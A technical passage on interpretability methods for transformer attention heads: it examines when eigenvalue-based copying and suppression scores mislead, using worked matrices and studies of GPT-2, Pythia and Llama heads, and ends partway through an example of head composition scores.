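$M_1$ and $M_2$ are both non-normal. A real matrix is normal if $MM^\top = M^\top M$, which is the same as having a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, possibly complex ones. Caravelli (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems*, lists symmetric, antisymmetric and orthogonal matrices among the normal ones. The usual measure of how far a matrix is from this class is Henrici's departure from normality. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, uses a version that runs from 0 to 1:

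$$\frac{\sqrt{\|M\|_F^2 - \sum_i |\lambda_i|^2}}{\|M\|_F}$$

For a normal matrix, the squared eigenvalues add up to the squared Frobenius norm, so the departure is 0. For $M_1$, the squared norm is 30 and the squared eigenvalues add up to 5, so the departure is √(25/30), or about 0.91. For $M_2$, it is 0.9999.

The missing part of the norm is output that the eigenvalues don't describe. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that when a normal matrix acts on a random vector of length 1, the average squared length of the output equals the average squared size of the eigenvalues. For $M_2$, the average squared size of the eigenvalues is 0.01, but the average squared length of the output is about 50. The paper shows that in general, conclusions of this kind hold only up to a factor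 of $\kappa^2$ in either direction, where $\kappa$ is the condition number of the eigenvectors, which is 1 when they are perpendicular and grows as they become more nearly parallel.

Non-normality also makes the eigenvalues sensitive to small changes in the matrix. Changing the bottom-left entry of $M_2$ from 0 to 0.1, which is 1% of the largest entry, changes the eigenvalues from 0.1 and 0.1 to 1.1 and −0.9, and the score falls from 1 to 0.1. Changing the entry to −0.1 gives the complex pair 0.1 ± i and a score of about 0.1. The trace is 0.2 in all three cases, so only the score's denominator changes.

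The Bauer–Fike theorem, which Caravelli covers, limits this effect. If a change to the matrix moves its output for every vector by at most ε times that vector's length, every new eigenvalue lies within κε of an old one. For $M_1$, κ is about 10. $M_2$ has only one independent eigenvector, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The pseudospectrum shows how far the eigenvalues could move. It is the set of all numbers that become eigenvalues after some change to the matrix smaller than a chosen ε. For a normal matrix, this is a disc of radius ε around each eigenvalue. For $M_2$ with ε = 0.1, it is a disc of radius about 1 around 0.1, which includes negative numbers, so even the signs of the eigenvalues are uncertain at that precision. *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) links the two measures in the special case where all but one of the eigenvectors are close to perpendicular. The normalised departure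 is then near 0 for κ near 1 and approaches 1 as κ grows.

The 64 × 64 shortcut for finding the eigenvalues discards the evidence of non-normality. *Transient Reserves* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a 2 × 2 matrix with a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Its writing half is the column (1, 0) and its reading half is the row (0, 1). Multiplying them in reverse order gives the number 0, which has no departure from normality, although the full matrix has a departure of 1.

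The departure still takes little compute to calculate. If $A$ is the writing half of a head and $B$ the reading half, the squared norm of $AB$ is the trace of $(A^\top A)(BB^\top)$, a product of two 64 × 64 matrices. Calculating pseudospectra requires a set of perpendicular directions that spans both what the head reads and what it writes, which takes at most 128 directions.

### A constant that cancels in the softmax

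$$M_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix misleads the score even though it is symmetric and therefore normal. Its eigenvalues are 5, −1 and −1, which gives a score of 3/7, or about 0.43. Every diagonal entry is positive, so attending to a token raises its own logit, but it raises the logits of the other two tokens by twice as much. Softmax, which converts logits into probabilities, depends only on the differences between logits, so the attended token becomes less likely. If all three tokens start with a probability of 33%, full attention to one of them reduces its probability to 16%.

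The repair is to subtract from each column its own mean, which changes no probability. In matrix form this is multiplication by

$$C = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $n$ ones. The columns of $M_3$ have a mean of 5/3. After centring, the diagonal entries are −2/3, all other entries are 1/3, and the eigenvalues are −1, −1 and 0. The score changes from 0.43 to −1.

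The problem can be worse in a head with 64 dimensions, because one large eigenvalue can outweigh many small ones. Suppose 63 eigenvalues are −1 and the last, which belongs to the direction that raises all logits equally, is 567. The score is then (567 − 63)/(567 + 63) = 0.8. With 50,257 tokens, the large eigenvalue corresponds to raising every logit by only about 0.011. Centring removes that eigenvalue, and the score becomes −1.

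Centring adds little computation, since it can be done by subtracting the mean row of the unembedding matrix from every row, and the 64 × 64 shortcut still works. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li applies a matrix of the same form to QK matrices, but there it acts on the dimensions of the residual stream, so it reproduces a step of layer normalisation and doesn't remove constants from the logits.

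A token can lose probability even when its centred logit change is positive, because centring subtracts the plain mean, which gives all tokens equal weight. A small change in a token's log-probability is its logit change minus the average logit change across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. For example, a column with entries 1, 3 and −4 already has mean 0, so centring leaves it unchanged. If the three tokens start at 10%, 80% and 10%, full attention to token 1 raises its logit by 1 but reduces its probability to 1.7%. A weight-level statistic can't correct for this, because the starting probabilities depend on the text.

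A head's output can also include a constant of another kind. The attention weights from any position add up to 1, so whatever all the columns share is added to the logits wherever the head attends. The mean column of $M_1$ is (−2, 3), and subtracting it gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

So $M_1$ combines a fixed preference for token 2 with ordinary copying. Attending to token 1 lowers token 1's logit compared with removing the head, but raises it by 2 compared with attending to token 2. The first comparison is useful for predicting what deleting the head would do, and the second for understanding how the head's output depends on the context.

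With three tokens, attending to a token can lower its own logit even after both subtractions. The matrix with rows (−2, −5, 7), (4, 7, −11) and (−2, −2, 4) has rows and columns that all add up to 0, so neither kind of centring changes it. Its eigenvalues are 0, 3 and 6, and its score is 1, but attending to token 1 lowers that token's logit by 2.

### A head that writes almost nothing

The score ignores the size of the weights, so the identity matrix multiplied by 0.001 still scores 1. With this matrix, full attention to a token multiplies its odds against any other token by only about 1.001, which rarely changes a prediction.

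The LessWrong post *an induction head in disguise chasing grammar in a character* calculates the copying score for the 24 heads of a small model and finds a single candidate for copying, with a score of 0.615. This score is far above what random weights would give, but it would be the same if the head's output were a thousand times smaller.

Reporting a size alongside the score fixes this. The mean diagonal entry (the trace divided by the number of tokens) is the average change in an attended token's own logit, and the Frobenius norm measures the head's total effect on all logits. A large gap between the two is a warning. For $M_2$, the mean diagonal entry is 0.1 and the norm is 10, so raising the attended token's own logit is a tiny part of what the head does.

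These sizes are easiest to compare within one layer. Because of the final layer normalisation, an entry of 0.1 in the expanded matrix doesn't always change a logit by 0.1.

### The symmetric part and its cost

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, $S = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^\top)$, and an antisymmetric part, $\tfrac{1}{2}(M - M^\top)$. The antisymmetric part has zeros on its diagonal, and for every combination of tokens $x$,

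$$x^\top M x = x^\top S x.$$

This quantity measures how much a combination of tokens raises its own logits. For a single token, it is the diagonal entry. If all the eigenvalues of $S$ are positive, no token or combination of tokens lowers its own logits. Positive eigenvalues of $M$ do not guarantee this.

If the copying score uses the eigenvalues of $S$ instead of those of $M$, the numerator stays the same because the two matrices have the same trace, but the denominator changes. The symmetric part of $M_1$ has eigenvalues of about 4.05 and −1.05, so the score drops from 1 to 0.59. The symmetric part of $M_2$ has eigenvalues 5.1 and −4.9, so the score drops from 1 to 0.02.

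The benefit of scoring the symmetric part is clearest for a head with one inner dimension. Such a head reads along one direction and writes along another, and the cosine $t$ of the angle between them measures how faithfully it copies. The matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue with the same sign as $t$, so the ordinary score is 1 whether $t$ is 0.01 or 1. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) shows that the eigenvalues of the symmetric part are proportional to $1 + t$ and $-(1 - t)$. They add up to $2t$ and their absolute values add up to 2, so the score for the symmetric part is $t$.

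The cost is that the guarantee is out of reach for nearly every real head. Write the expanded matrix as $AB$ again, and let $p = A^\top x$ and $q = Bx$, which are both lists of 64 numbers. Then

$$x^\top M x = p \cdot q = \tfrac{1}{4}|p + q|^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}|p - q|^2.$$

If the 64 directions that the head reads and the 64 that it writes are all linearly independent, every choice of $p$ and $q$ comes from some $x$. The expression then consists of 64 positive squares and 64 negative ones, so $S$ has exactly 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues. O'Desky proves this for QK matrices and found it in all 9,512 heads of 14 models. The argument requires only that the matrix be a product of two thin factors, so it also holds for OV matrices.

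A symmetric matrix with 64 positive eigenvalues is an exception, but almost any tiny change to its weights would add 64 small negative ones. The number of positive eigenvalues of $S$ is therefore useless as a copying statistic, and only their sizes are informative.

Miscounting eigenvalues has already produced a false lead. O'Desky describes an analysis by Migliarini of one GPT-2 head, in which 33 of 64 eigenvalues of the symmetric part of the QK matrix were negative. Migliarini suggested that these negative eigenvalues caused the head's self-suppressing behaviour. But the symmetric part has 128 nonzero eigenvalues, and exactly 64 of them are negative, as in other heads. The 33 were the negative ones among the 64 largest in absolute value.

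Some negative eigenvalues don't correspond to anything a reader would call suppression. In the earlier table with "Mary", "New" and "York", the head lowers only "Mary", yet the symmetric part has eigenvalues 4, −1 and −2. The −1 belongs to the combination "New" minus twice "York". Attention weights can't be negative, so this combination describes a contrast between contexts rather than the effect of any one context. The −1 arises because taking the symmetric part turns the effect of "New" on "York" into two effects of half the size, one in each direction.

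Computing the eigenvalues of $S$ takes little more work than before. They are half the eigenvalues of a 128 × 128 matrix made of four blocks:

$$\begin{pmatrix} BA & BB^\top \\ A^\top A & A^\top B^\top \end{pmatrix}$$

### The repairs on the same matrices

| | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ | 0.001 × identity (two tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue copying score | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Score after centring | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
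| Score of the symmetric part | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Score of the symmetric part, centred first | 0.37 | −0.70 | −1 | 1 |
| Tokens that raise themselves after centring | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Mean diagonal entry after centring | 1 | −2.45 | −0.67 | 0.0005 |
| Frobenius norm before centring | 5.5 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 0.0014 |
| Departure from normality before centring | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

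Centring doesn't help with $M_1$, the symmetric part doesn't help with $M_3$, and only the sizes expose the nearly silent head.

$M_2$ scores −1 after centring only because it has two tokens, so raising one is the same as lowering the other. If $M_2$ described two tokens in a vocabulary of 50,257 and the head had no effect on the rest, the column means would be close to zero. The centred score would then be 0.999, and both tokens would still raise themselves. The score of the symmetric part would still be about 0.02, so it is the better safeguard against side effects.

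The most direct way to check for self-lowering tokens is to examine the diagonal. Each entry is the dot product of two 64-number vectors, so computing the whole diagonal takes about 3.2 million multiplications. The question raised by $M_1$ can then be answered by counting the negative entries after centring, without computing eigenvalues.

### Non-normality in trained heads

Most of the measurements so far that bear on how often trained heads resemble $M_1$ or $M_2$ are of QK matrices. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li calculated the departure from normality and several related quantities for the QK matrices of seven models, including GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. One was the antisymmetric share, the norm of the antisymmetric part divided by the norm of the whole matrix. Li compared the heads of GPT-2 small with random matrices that had the same singular values. The random matrices had an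 antisymmetric share of about 0.71, and 140 of the 144 heads differed clearly from that value.

O'Desky found that trained QK matrices tend to be more symmetric than random ones. Across the 14 models, 76% to 99% of heads were above the random baseline. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that training makes these matrices more normal. An antisymmetric matrix is also normal, so a head's matrix can have a large antisymmetric share and still be exactly normal.

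Li found that heads with a larger departure tended to have lower previous-token scores in all seven models, after allowing for the antisymmetric share.

*The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention* (Jamil and Kapadia, 2026) splits attention scores into symmetric and antisymmetric parts in 1,776 heads from five models. Every head had at least one eigenvalue with a positive real part, so the presence of such an eigenvalue alone can't distinguish one kind of head from another.

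There appears to be no comparable survey of OV matrices. The nearest work, *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method* (Li and Altafini, 2026), combines the value and output weights of all heads in a layer into one matrix. Token vectors became slightly more aligned with that matrix's leading eigenvector as they passed through nearly every layer of GPT-2, GPT-Neo and BERT. This calculation left out the MLPs. In some variants of ALBERT, a model that uses the same weights in every layer, the leading eigenvalue was complex, which is impossible for a symmetric matrix. But a sum over heads can't show how non-normal each head is, and a copying head and a suppressing head in the same layer could cancel.

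If a head's value and output weights were independent random numbers, the squared eigenvalues of its OV matrix would account for roughly 64/(2 × 768), or 4%, of the squared norm, and its departure from normality would be about 0.98. A high departure is therefore the default for a matrix that reads from and writes to a few unrelated directions, so a survey would have to report how far trained heads fall below 0.98.

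Attention patterns are a different kind of matrix, but they provide stronger evidence that eigenvalues can mislead in trained models. An attention pattern has a row and a column for each position in a text and contains a head's attention weights. *Transient Reserves* (Li, July 2026) studied these patterns in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B. Heads can't attend to later positions, so the matrices are triangular and their eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, which measure each position's attention to itself. For the previous-token head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, all the eigenvalues except one that is always 1 are close to zero, even though the head moves information from every position to the next. $M_2$ has the same defect, with nearly all of its effect off the diagonal.

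Li then averaged the heads in each layer, multiplied the averages through all the layers, and measured how much of the difference between positions survived. A simple prediction of this amount, based on the largest eigenvalue of each layer's matrix, was too low by a factor of about 29 million in GPT-2 small, 7 million in Pythia-410m and 130 billion in Llama-3-8B. When Li shuffled the attention weights within each row, the prediction for GPT-2 small was off by a factor of only 4.8, so training had caused most of the error in that model. In the two larger models, the predictions for shuffled weights were far too high.

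These factors don't carry over to copying scores. The errors accumulate over 12 to 32 layers, and the calculation omits the residual connections and the OV matrices. Li also notes that the eigenvalue prediction is only a heuristic for a product of different matrices. When Li allowed for residual connections in GPT-2 small, the error shrank to a factor of about 300.

Li also tested whether measures of non-normality help identify what heads do. Adding them to eigenvalues and simpler statistics improved predictions of previous-token scores in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, but not reliably in Pythia-410m. It didn't improve predictions of induction scores in any of the three.

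## Suppression: negative scores and what they miss

Reversing the sign of a head's output weights reverses the sign of every eigenvalue of its expanded OV matrix. A head with an eigenvalue copying score of 0.9 then scores −0.9 and lowers every logit it used to raise. In this narrow sense, suppression is copying with the sign reversed, so a matrix with a misleading score still has a misleading score when negated. For example, $-M_1$ scores −1, although attending to token 1 raises that token's own logit by 1.

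Suppressing heads in trained models differ from copying heads in more than sign. The most thoroughly studied suppressing head is head 10.7 (L10H7) of GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had labelled a negative name mover. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues set out to explain what it does on ordinary web text.

### The three parts of copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues define copy suppression by three steps: earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text, an attention head attends to that earlier occurrence, and the head lowers the token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" as the next token. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

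To see how often this happens, they sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its total benefit to the model. They read the earlier layers' predictions with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model. They counted a case as copy suppression if a token from the text was among the ten most likely predictions at the head's input, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three conditions.

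### The weight test and the check on real text

The suppression step can be tested from the weights with a matrix in which each column shows how attending to one token affects the logits. For 84.70% of GPT-2 small's vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that head 10.7 lowered most, compared with 0.02% for a random ordering. For 98.86%, it was in the lowest 5% of the column, or roughly 2,500 entries.

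Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "their". A logit change is a dot product with a word's unembedding vector, and these words tend to have shorter vectors than average, so the head has less effect on their logits. Function words are a tiny part of the vocabulary but a large part of ordinary text, so the weight test could overstate how often the head suppresses what it attends to.

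McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the test on real text, using all pairs of positions where the head gave the earlier token more than 10% of its attention. In 78.24% of these pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed. Although the two tests count tokens differently, their results are close, which is good evidence that the weights describe the head's behaviour.

The choice of ten matters a great deal, because the attended token was the most suppressed in only about 36% of the pairs. In another 42%, it was among the ten most suppressed but not first. In 90% of those, the most suppressed token was a close relative of the attended one, such as "prison" for "prisons" or "wrapping" for "Wrap". The head seems to suppress a word together with its variants, so a test that counts only the most suppressed token would miss much of what it does.

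If a head passes the strict rank test for every token, its eigenvalue score must be negative once constants are removed from the logits. Each column then averages zero, and its lowest entry is the diagonal one, which must be negative unless the whole column is zero. The diagonal entries therefore add up to a negative trace. A negative score doesn't guarantee that a head passes the rank test, as the negative of $M_1$ shows, so passing the test is stronger evidence of suppression.

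### The effective embedding

These percentages come from the version of the expanded OV matrix that has the first MLP's output in place of the embedding:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

McDougall and colleagues call this output, $\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$, the effective embedding.

GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. Earlier work had found that later layers often identify a token from the first MLP's output. To test that finding, McDougall and colleagues deleted the original embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP added its output. The average loss over 3,000 documents fell from 3.047 to 3.044, so the later layers can evidently work without the original embedding.

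A score computed from the original embedding would therefore describe an input that head 10.7 hardly needs, and could even have the wrong sign. If the first MLP turned every embedding into its negative, all the eigenvalues would change sign and a copying head would look like a suppressing one. A real MLP's effect is more complicated, but it could still cause partial versions of this error, which the score would not reveal. Researchers who report a negative score should state which embedding they used.

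The right input also varies between heads. Head 1.5 of the same model, discussed below, uses the sum of the original and effective embeddings. For head 10.7, the effective embedding is only an approximation. When McDougall and colleagues projected the head's key inputs for the two most attended tokens in a text onto those tokens' effective embeddings, attention to them fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21.

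They got closer by running the model with each position attending only to itself and the start-of-text token, and recording the residual stream just before head 10.7. The median fall was then 0.06. This requires running the model, but it also gives one vector per token, so the 64 × 64 shortcut works.

### Attending to what the model predicts

An OV matrix can show that a head lowers the logit of any token it attends to, but not when the head attends to a token. Suppose two heads share such a matrix. The first attends to whichever earlier token the model is about to predict. The second always attends to the current token, so it discourages the model from repeating that token immediately, whether or not any layer had predicted the repetition. Only the first head performs copy suppression, but the two heads have identical OV statistics.

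The difference lies in the QK matrix. McDougall and colleagues built a version of this matrix with a row for each predicted token, represented by its unembedding vector, and a column for each attended token, represented by its effective embedding. If head 10.7 attends to tokens that the model is predicting, the diagonal entry should be the largest in its row. This was true for 95.72% of the vocabulary.

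Because GPT-2 small's embedding and unembedding are the same matrix, a head that matches identical tokens might also do well on this test. To rule this out, a control used effective embeddings on both sides, so that the rows represented tokens in the text rather than predictions. The diagonal entries of head 10.7 ranked much worse in this control, while those of duplicate-token head 3.0 ranked better. The name movers did poorly on every version of the test, with a best median rank of 561.

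An intervention on the IOI task further supports this. Head 10.7 normally attends more to the correct name, which the name movers predict, than to the repeated one. McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to this head with their output on sentences containing three unrelated names. The difference in attention shrank to 0.08. For head 11.10, the other negative name mover, it shrank to 0.0006.

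They also ran the QK test on every head in GPT-2 medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most suppressed the correct name on the IOI task. This result is closer to real detection than the results for head 10.7, because they developed the test on a different model. But it covers few positive cases, and the statistic that found them came from the QK matrix.

### Suppression in other circumstances

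Other studies describe suppressing heads that don't, or may not, fit the three-part definition. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found a copying head and a suppressing head that attend to the same tokens in a small model trained to sort lists. The paper calls this copy suppression, but the heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't respond to the copying head's output. It seems to make small corrections to the copying head, and its OV matrix alone wouldn't distinguish it from a head like 10.7.

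*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examined how models list several correct answers to one question. In later layers, attention to the answers already given lowers their logits, which helps the model avoid repeating them. This could be copy suppression if the model was about to repeat an answer, but the same mechanism could also work when the model wasn't predicting a repeat.

Sometimes one word in the prompt causes suppression. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) studied pairs of prompts with and without a negation in Google's Gemma 3 12B. On the negated prompts, the researchers replaced the outputs of five selected heads with those from the matching prompts without the negation. This shifted the normalised gap between the original answer and the alternative by 21.4%, compared with an average of 2.1% for random sets of heads. In the 4B model, the figures were 29.5% and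 12.0%.

For one of the five heads, restoring only what it took from the answer tokens raised the original answer's probability by about 14%. The head's weights are the same whether or not the prompt contains the negation, so no statistic computed from them can show whether the head is suppressing the answer in a given prompt.

### How suppression develops in training

A suppressing head's attention pattern and output can develop at different times. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tracked three Pythia models on the IOI task during training. Early on, all three ranked the repeated name above the correct one. At its worst checkpoint, the 160M model ranked the correct name higher on only 31.7% of prompts. A group of heads that copied the repeated name was part of the cause.

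Dahiya and Blondin then found the suppressing head in the finished model that was most harmful to replace with its average output, and traced it back through the checkpoints. In the 160M model, this was head 8.9.

| Checkpoint of Pythia 160M | Attention to the second mention of the repeated name | Direct effect on that name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst (step 2,000) | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 1,000 steps later | 0.849 | −1.338 |
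| End of training | 0.934 | −6.22 |

In the first interval, the attention grew about 97-fold and the effect about 39-fold, so the new attention pattern can explain most of the change. In the second, attention rose by only a tenth while the effect more than quadrupled, so most of that growth probably came from changes in what the head writes. This division is rough, because the head also takes information from other positions. Computing the OV and QK statistics at each checkpoint would separate the two contributions better.

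Dahiya and Blondin also copied the head's four weight matrices from the end of training into the early model and left everything else unchanged. The average logit difference between the correct and the repeated name rose from −0.753 to +0.849, which is 35% of the improvement by the end of training. The same transplant produced 68% of the improvement in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model. This is encouraging for weight statistics, which rely on the assumption that much of a mechanism can be found in the weights of a single head.

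A negative score doesn't show whether suppression helps or harms performance on a given task. Head 8.9 improves the model's answers by making the wrong name less likely. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 makes the correct name less likely, because the model's name movers predict that name.

It is still unclear why such heads form. McDougall and colleagues suggested that they might reduce overconfidence, correct naive copying by earlier layers, or stop a shared embedding and unembedding matrix from making the model repeat the current token. The third can't be the whole explanation, since Pythia has separate matrices and still develops suppressing heads. Copying comes before suppression in Pythia, which fits the second suggestion, but Dahiya and Blondin's experiments don't show why it comes first.

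### How much of head 10.7 is copy suppression?

McDougall and colleagues tested their explanation by removing everything else the head does. They kept the head's output from an attended token only if that token's predicted probability was in the top 5% for tokens in the text, and replaced the other outputs with averages. From what remained, they kept only the part that directly lowered the attended token's logit.

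They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average divergence when only copy suppression remains, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ the average when the head's whole direct effect is replaced by its mean, then

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}.$$

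The result was 76.9%. Other measures and other restrictions gave quite different figures:

| Restriction on head 10.7 | Measure | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|
| Attended tokens and output | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Output only | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Attended tokens only | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Attended tokens and output | Net change in loss | 82% |
| Attended tokens and output | Absolute change in loss | 45% |
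| Attention recalculated from predictions of the exact token | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related tokens and fitted factors for each token | KL divergence | 61% |

Head 10.7 scored 76.9%. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same restrictions to the other heads in the last three layers, head 10.7 still scored highest, but many others also exceeded 50%. So its score doesn't mean that three quarters of its effect comes from something other heads lack.

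The 82% and 45% figures differ because the head makes almost as many predictions worse as it makes better. These changes partly cancel in the net figure but not in the absolute one.

The last two rows are the most relevant to weight statistics. In both, McDougall and colleagues left the head's output alone and recalculated its attention to each token using only the part of the residual stream that points along that token's unembedding vector. This simplification, which the QK weight test also makes, preserved only 25% of the effect. Adding related tokens, and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, raised this to 61%. So the QK weight test can correctly show that the head attends to predicted tokens and still miss much of what determines its attention.

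### Tokens that avoid themselves

Some heads suppress attention rather than logits. Head L1H5 of GPT-2 small attends from a word to others of the same kind, such as from "cat" to "dog" or from "red" to "blue", but avoids attending to the same word, even when that word occurs several times. Removing the position embeddings or the first attention layer makes almost no difference, so the behaviour depends on which tokens are present rather than their order. These attention patterns do not show what the head writes, and its OV matrix could copy, suppress or do neither.

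This is the head whose negative eigenvalues O'Desky recounted and found to be no more numerous than those of other heads. They are still necessary for the behaviour. Let $x$ and $y$ be the vectors for "cat" and "dog", and let $W$ be the QK matrix. If each word gives the other a higher attention score than it gives itself, then

$$x^\top W y > x^\top W x \quad\text{and}\quad y^\top W x > y^\top W y.$$

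Adding the two inequalities and moving everything to one side gives

$$(x-y)^\top W (x-y) < 0,$$

which is impossible unless the symmetric part of $W$ has a negative eigenvalue. What distinguishes head 1.5 is that the differences between related words lie largely along its negative directions.

A small example shows how badly the eigenvalue score can misrepresent such a head. Let "cat" be (1, 0.5), "dog" (1, −0.5), "red" (−1, 0.5) and "blue" (−1, −0.5), where the first number represents the category and the second separates its members. Let $W$ have 2 and −2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The scores from "cat" are then 2.5 for "dog", 1.5 for "cat", −1.5 for "blue" and −2.5 for "red". The other three words follow the same pattern, so each word gives its highest score to the other member of its category. The expanded QK matrix has nonzero eigenvalues 8 and −2, which give an eigenvalue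 score of 0.6, and its diagonal entries are all positive. Both statistics therefore suggest a head that attends to identical tokens.

Shrinking the negative eigenvalues of head 1.5 makes its tokens attend to themselves more. This does not confirm the eigenvalues' role in suppression, because the same change raises every token's score with itself in any head. Similarly, setting all the negative eigenvalues to zero makes mutual avoidance impossible in any head whose QK matrix is symmetric. A more informative statistic would be the share of tokens that give a closely related token a higher score than they give themselves.

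Negative QK scores can also mislead. In the small IOI model described earlier, the second head's QK matrix has an eigenvalue of about −17.5 and a score of −0.65, which Adhikari interprets as strong suppression of attention. But attention weights depend only on the differences between entries in the same row, so a matrix whose entries are all −1 has a score of −1 but no effect on attention.

### Larger models and antonym heads

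Most of the evidence on suppression in larger models is behavioural. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each head suppressed the correct name on the IOI task and the token that would continue a repeated random sequence. They found heads that suppressed both in several model families, including in a Pythia model with over 6 billion parameters.

In Llama 2 7B and 13B, they found heads that suppress copying on ordinary text, but with much weaker direct effects. They suggest that models with more heads spread suppression among them. Some of these heads did not suppress tokens on repeated random sequences. On the IOI task, the Llama models had no clear division between heads that raised the correct name and heads that lowered it, so the task would be a poor source of labels for these models. If many heads each suppress weakly, a ranking by size might miss them all, but a statistic that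 ignores size could still flag each one.

*antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* examines eigenvalues in larger models for a different kind of head, the antonym head, which raises the logit of a word's opposite, such as "cold" after attending to "hot". In the example from Pythia-1b, head 9.1, the largest eigenvalues have negative real parts. Antonym heads in the other model sizes and families studied show similar patterns.

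Two tokens are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose that attending to "hot" lowers "hot" by 1 and raises "cold" by 1, and that attending to "cold" does the reverse:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 0 and −2, so the score is −1. Each token also lowers its own logit most, so the head passes the rank test for suppression. A head that only lowered the attended token's logit would get the same results on both tests. The largest positive entry in each column distinguishes the two heads. For the antonym head, this entry is as large in magnitude as the negative one and always belongs to the opposite word.

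## Composition: measuring whether one head reads another

The scores for copying and suppression describe one head at a time, but heads in different layers often work together. In the IOI task, name mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 small attends to the right name partly because S-inhibition heads in earlier layers changed the residual stream it reads. Finding such links in the weights requires a statistic for pairs of heads.

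### Three ways to read another head's output

A head writes to the residual stream through its output weights, and a later head can read the result through its query, key or value weights. Elhage and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of composition:

- In query composition, the earlier head's output changes the later head's queries. S-inhibition heads influence the name movers this way.
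- In key composition, it changes the later head's keys. A previous-token head stores information about the token before each position, and an induction head's keys pick that information up.
- In value composition, it changes what the later head moves. Duplicate-token head 3.0 marks a token as a repeat, and S-inhibition head 7.9 passes this on when it attends to the token.

Query and key composition affect where the later head attends. Value composition does not change its attention pattern, so the two heads act like a single "virtual" head. The virtual head's attention pattern is the product of the two patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of the two OV matrices. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back.

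Each kind of composition has its own matrix product. Before scaling, the attention score between a current position $x$ and an attended position $y$ is $x^\top W_{QK}\, y$. In key composition, $y$ contains the output of an earlier head, and the product is $W_{QK}W_{OV}$, where $W_{QK}$ belongs to the later head and $W_{OV}$ to the earlier one. In query composition, $x$ contains that output, and the product is $W_{QK}^\top W_{OV}$. In value composition, the product is the later head's OV matrix times the earlier head's.

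### The composition score

Let $W_1$ be the earlier head's OV matrix and $W_2$ the later head's matrix from the relevant product. The composition score is

$$\text{CS} = \frac{\|W_2 W_1\|_F}{\|W_2\|_F\,\|W_1\|_F}.$$

It ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if either matrix is multiplied by a constant. Yamagiwa and colleagues use the singular value decomposition to show what it measures. If $u_j$ are the directions that the earlier head writes, $v_i$ the directions that the later head reads, and $\sigma_j$ and $\tau_i$ the corresponding singular values, then

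$$\text{CS}^2 = \sum_{i,j} \frac{\tau_i^2}{\sum_k \tau_k^2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}\,(v_i\cdot u_j)^2.$$

The squared score is thus a weighted average of squared cosines, and the weights depend on how strongly each head uses each direction.

This formula also gives the score expected by chance. The squared cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages $1/d$, whatever the singular values, so random matrices have a score of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. In GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, that is about 0.036. Elhage and colleagues estimated this baseline from random matrices of the same shapes and subtracted it from each score.

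A small example shows how the score works. Take a residual stream with four dimensions and an earlier head that reads dimensions 1 and 2. It writes the first to dimension 3 with strength 3 and the second to dimension 4 with strength 1. Two later heads, A and B, have different keys:

$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\3&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}\quad
W_{QK}^{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&3&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}\quad
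W_{QK}^{B} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&3\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

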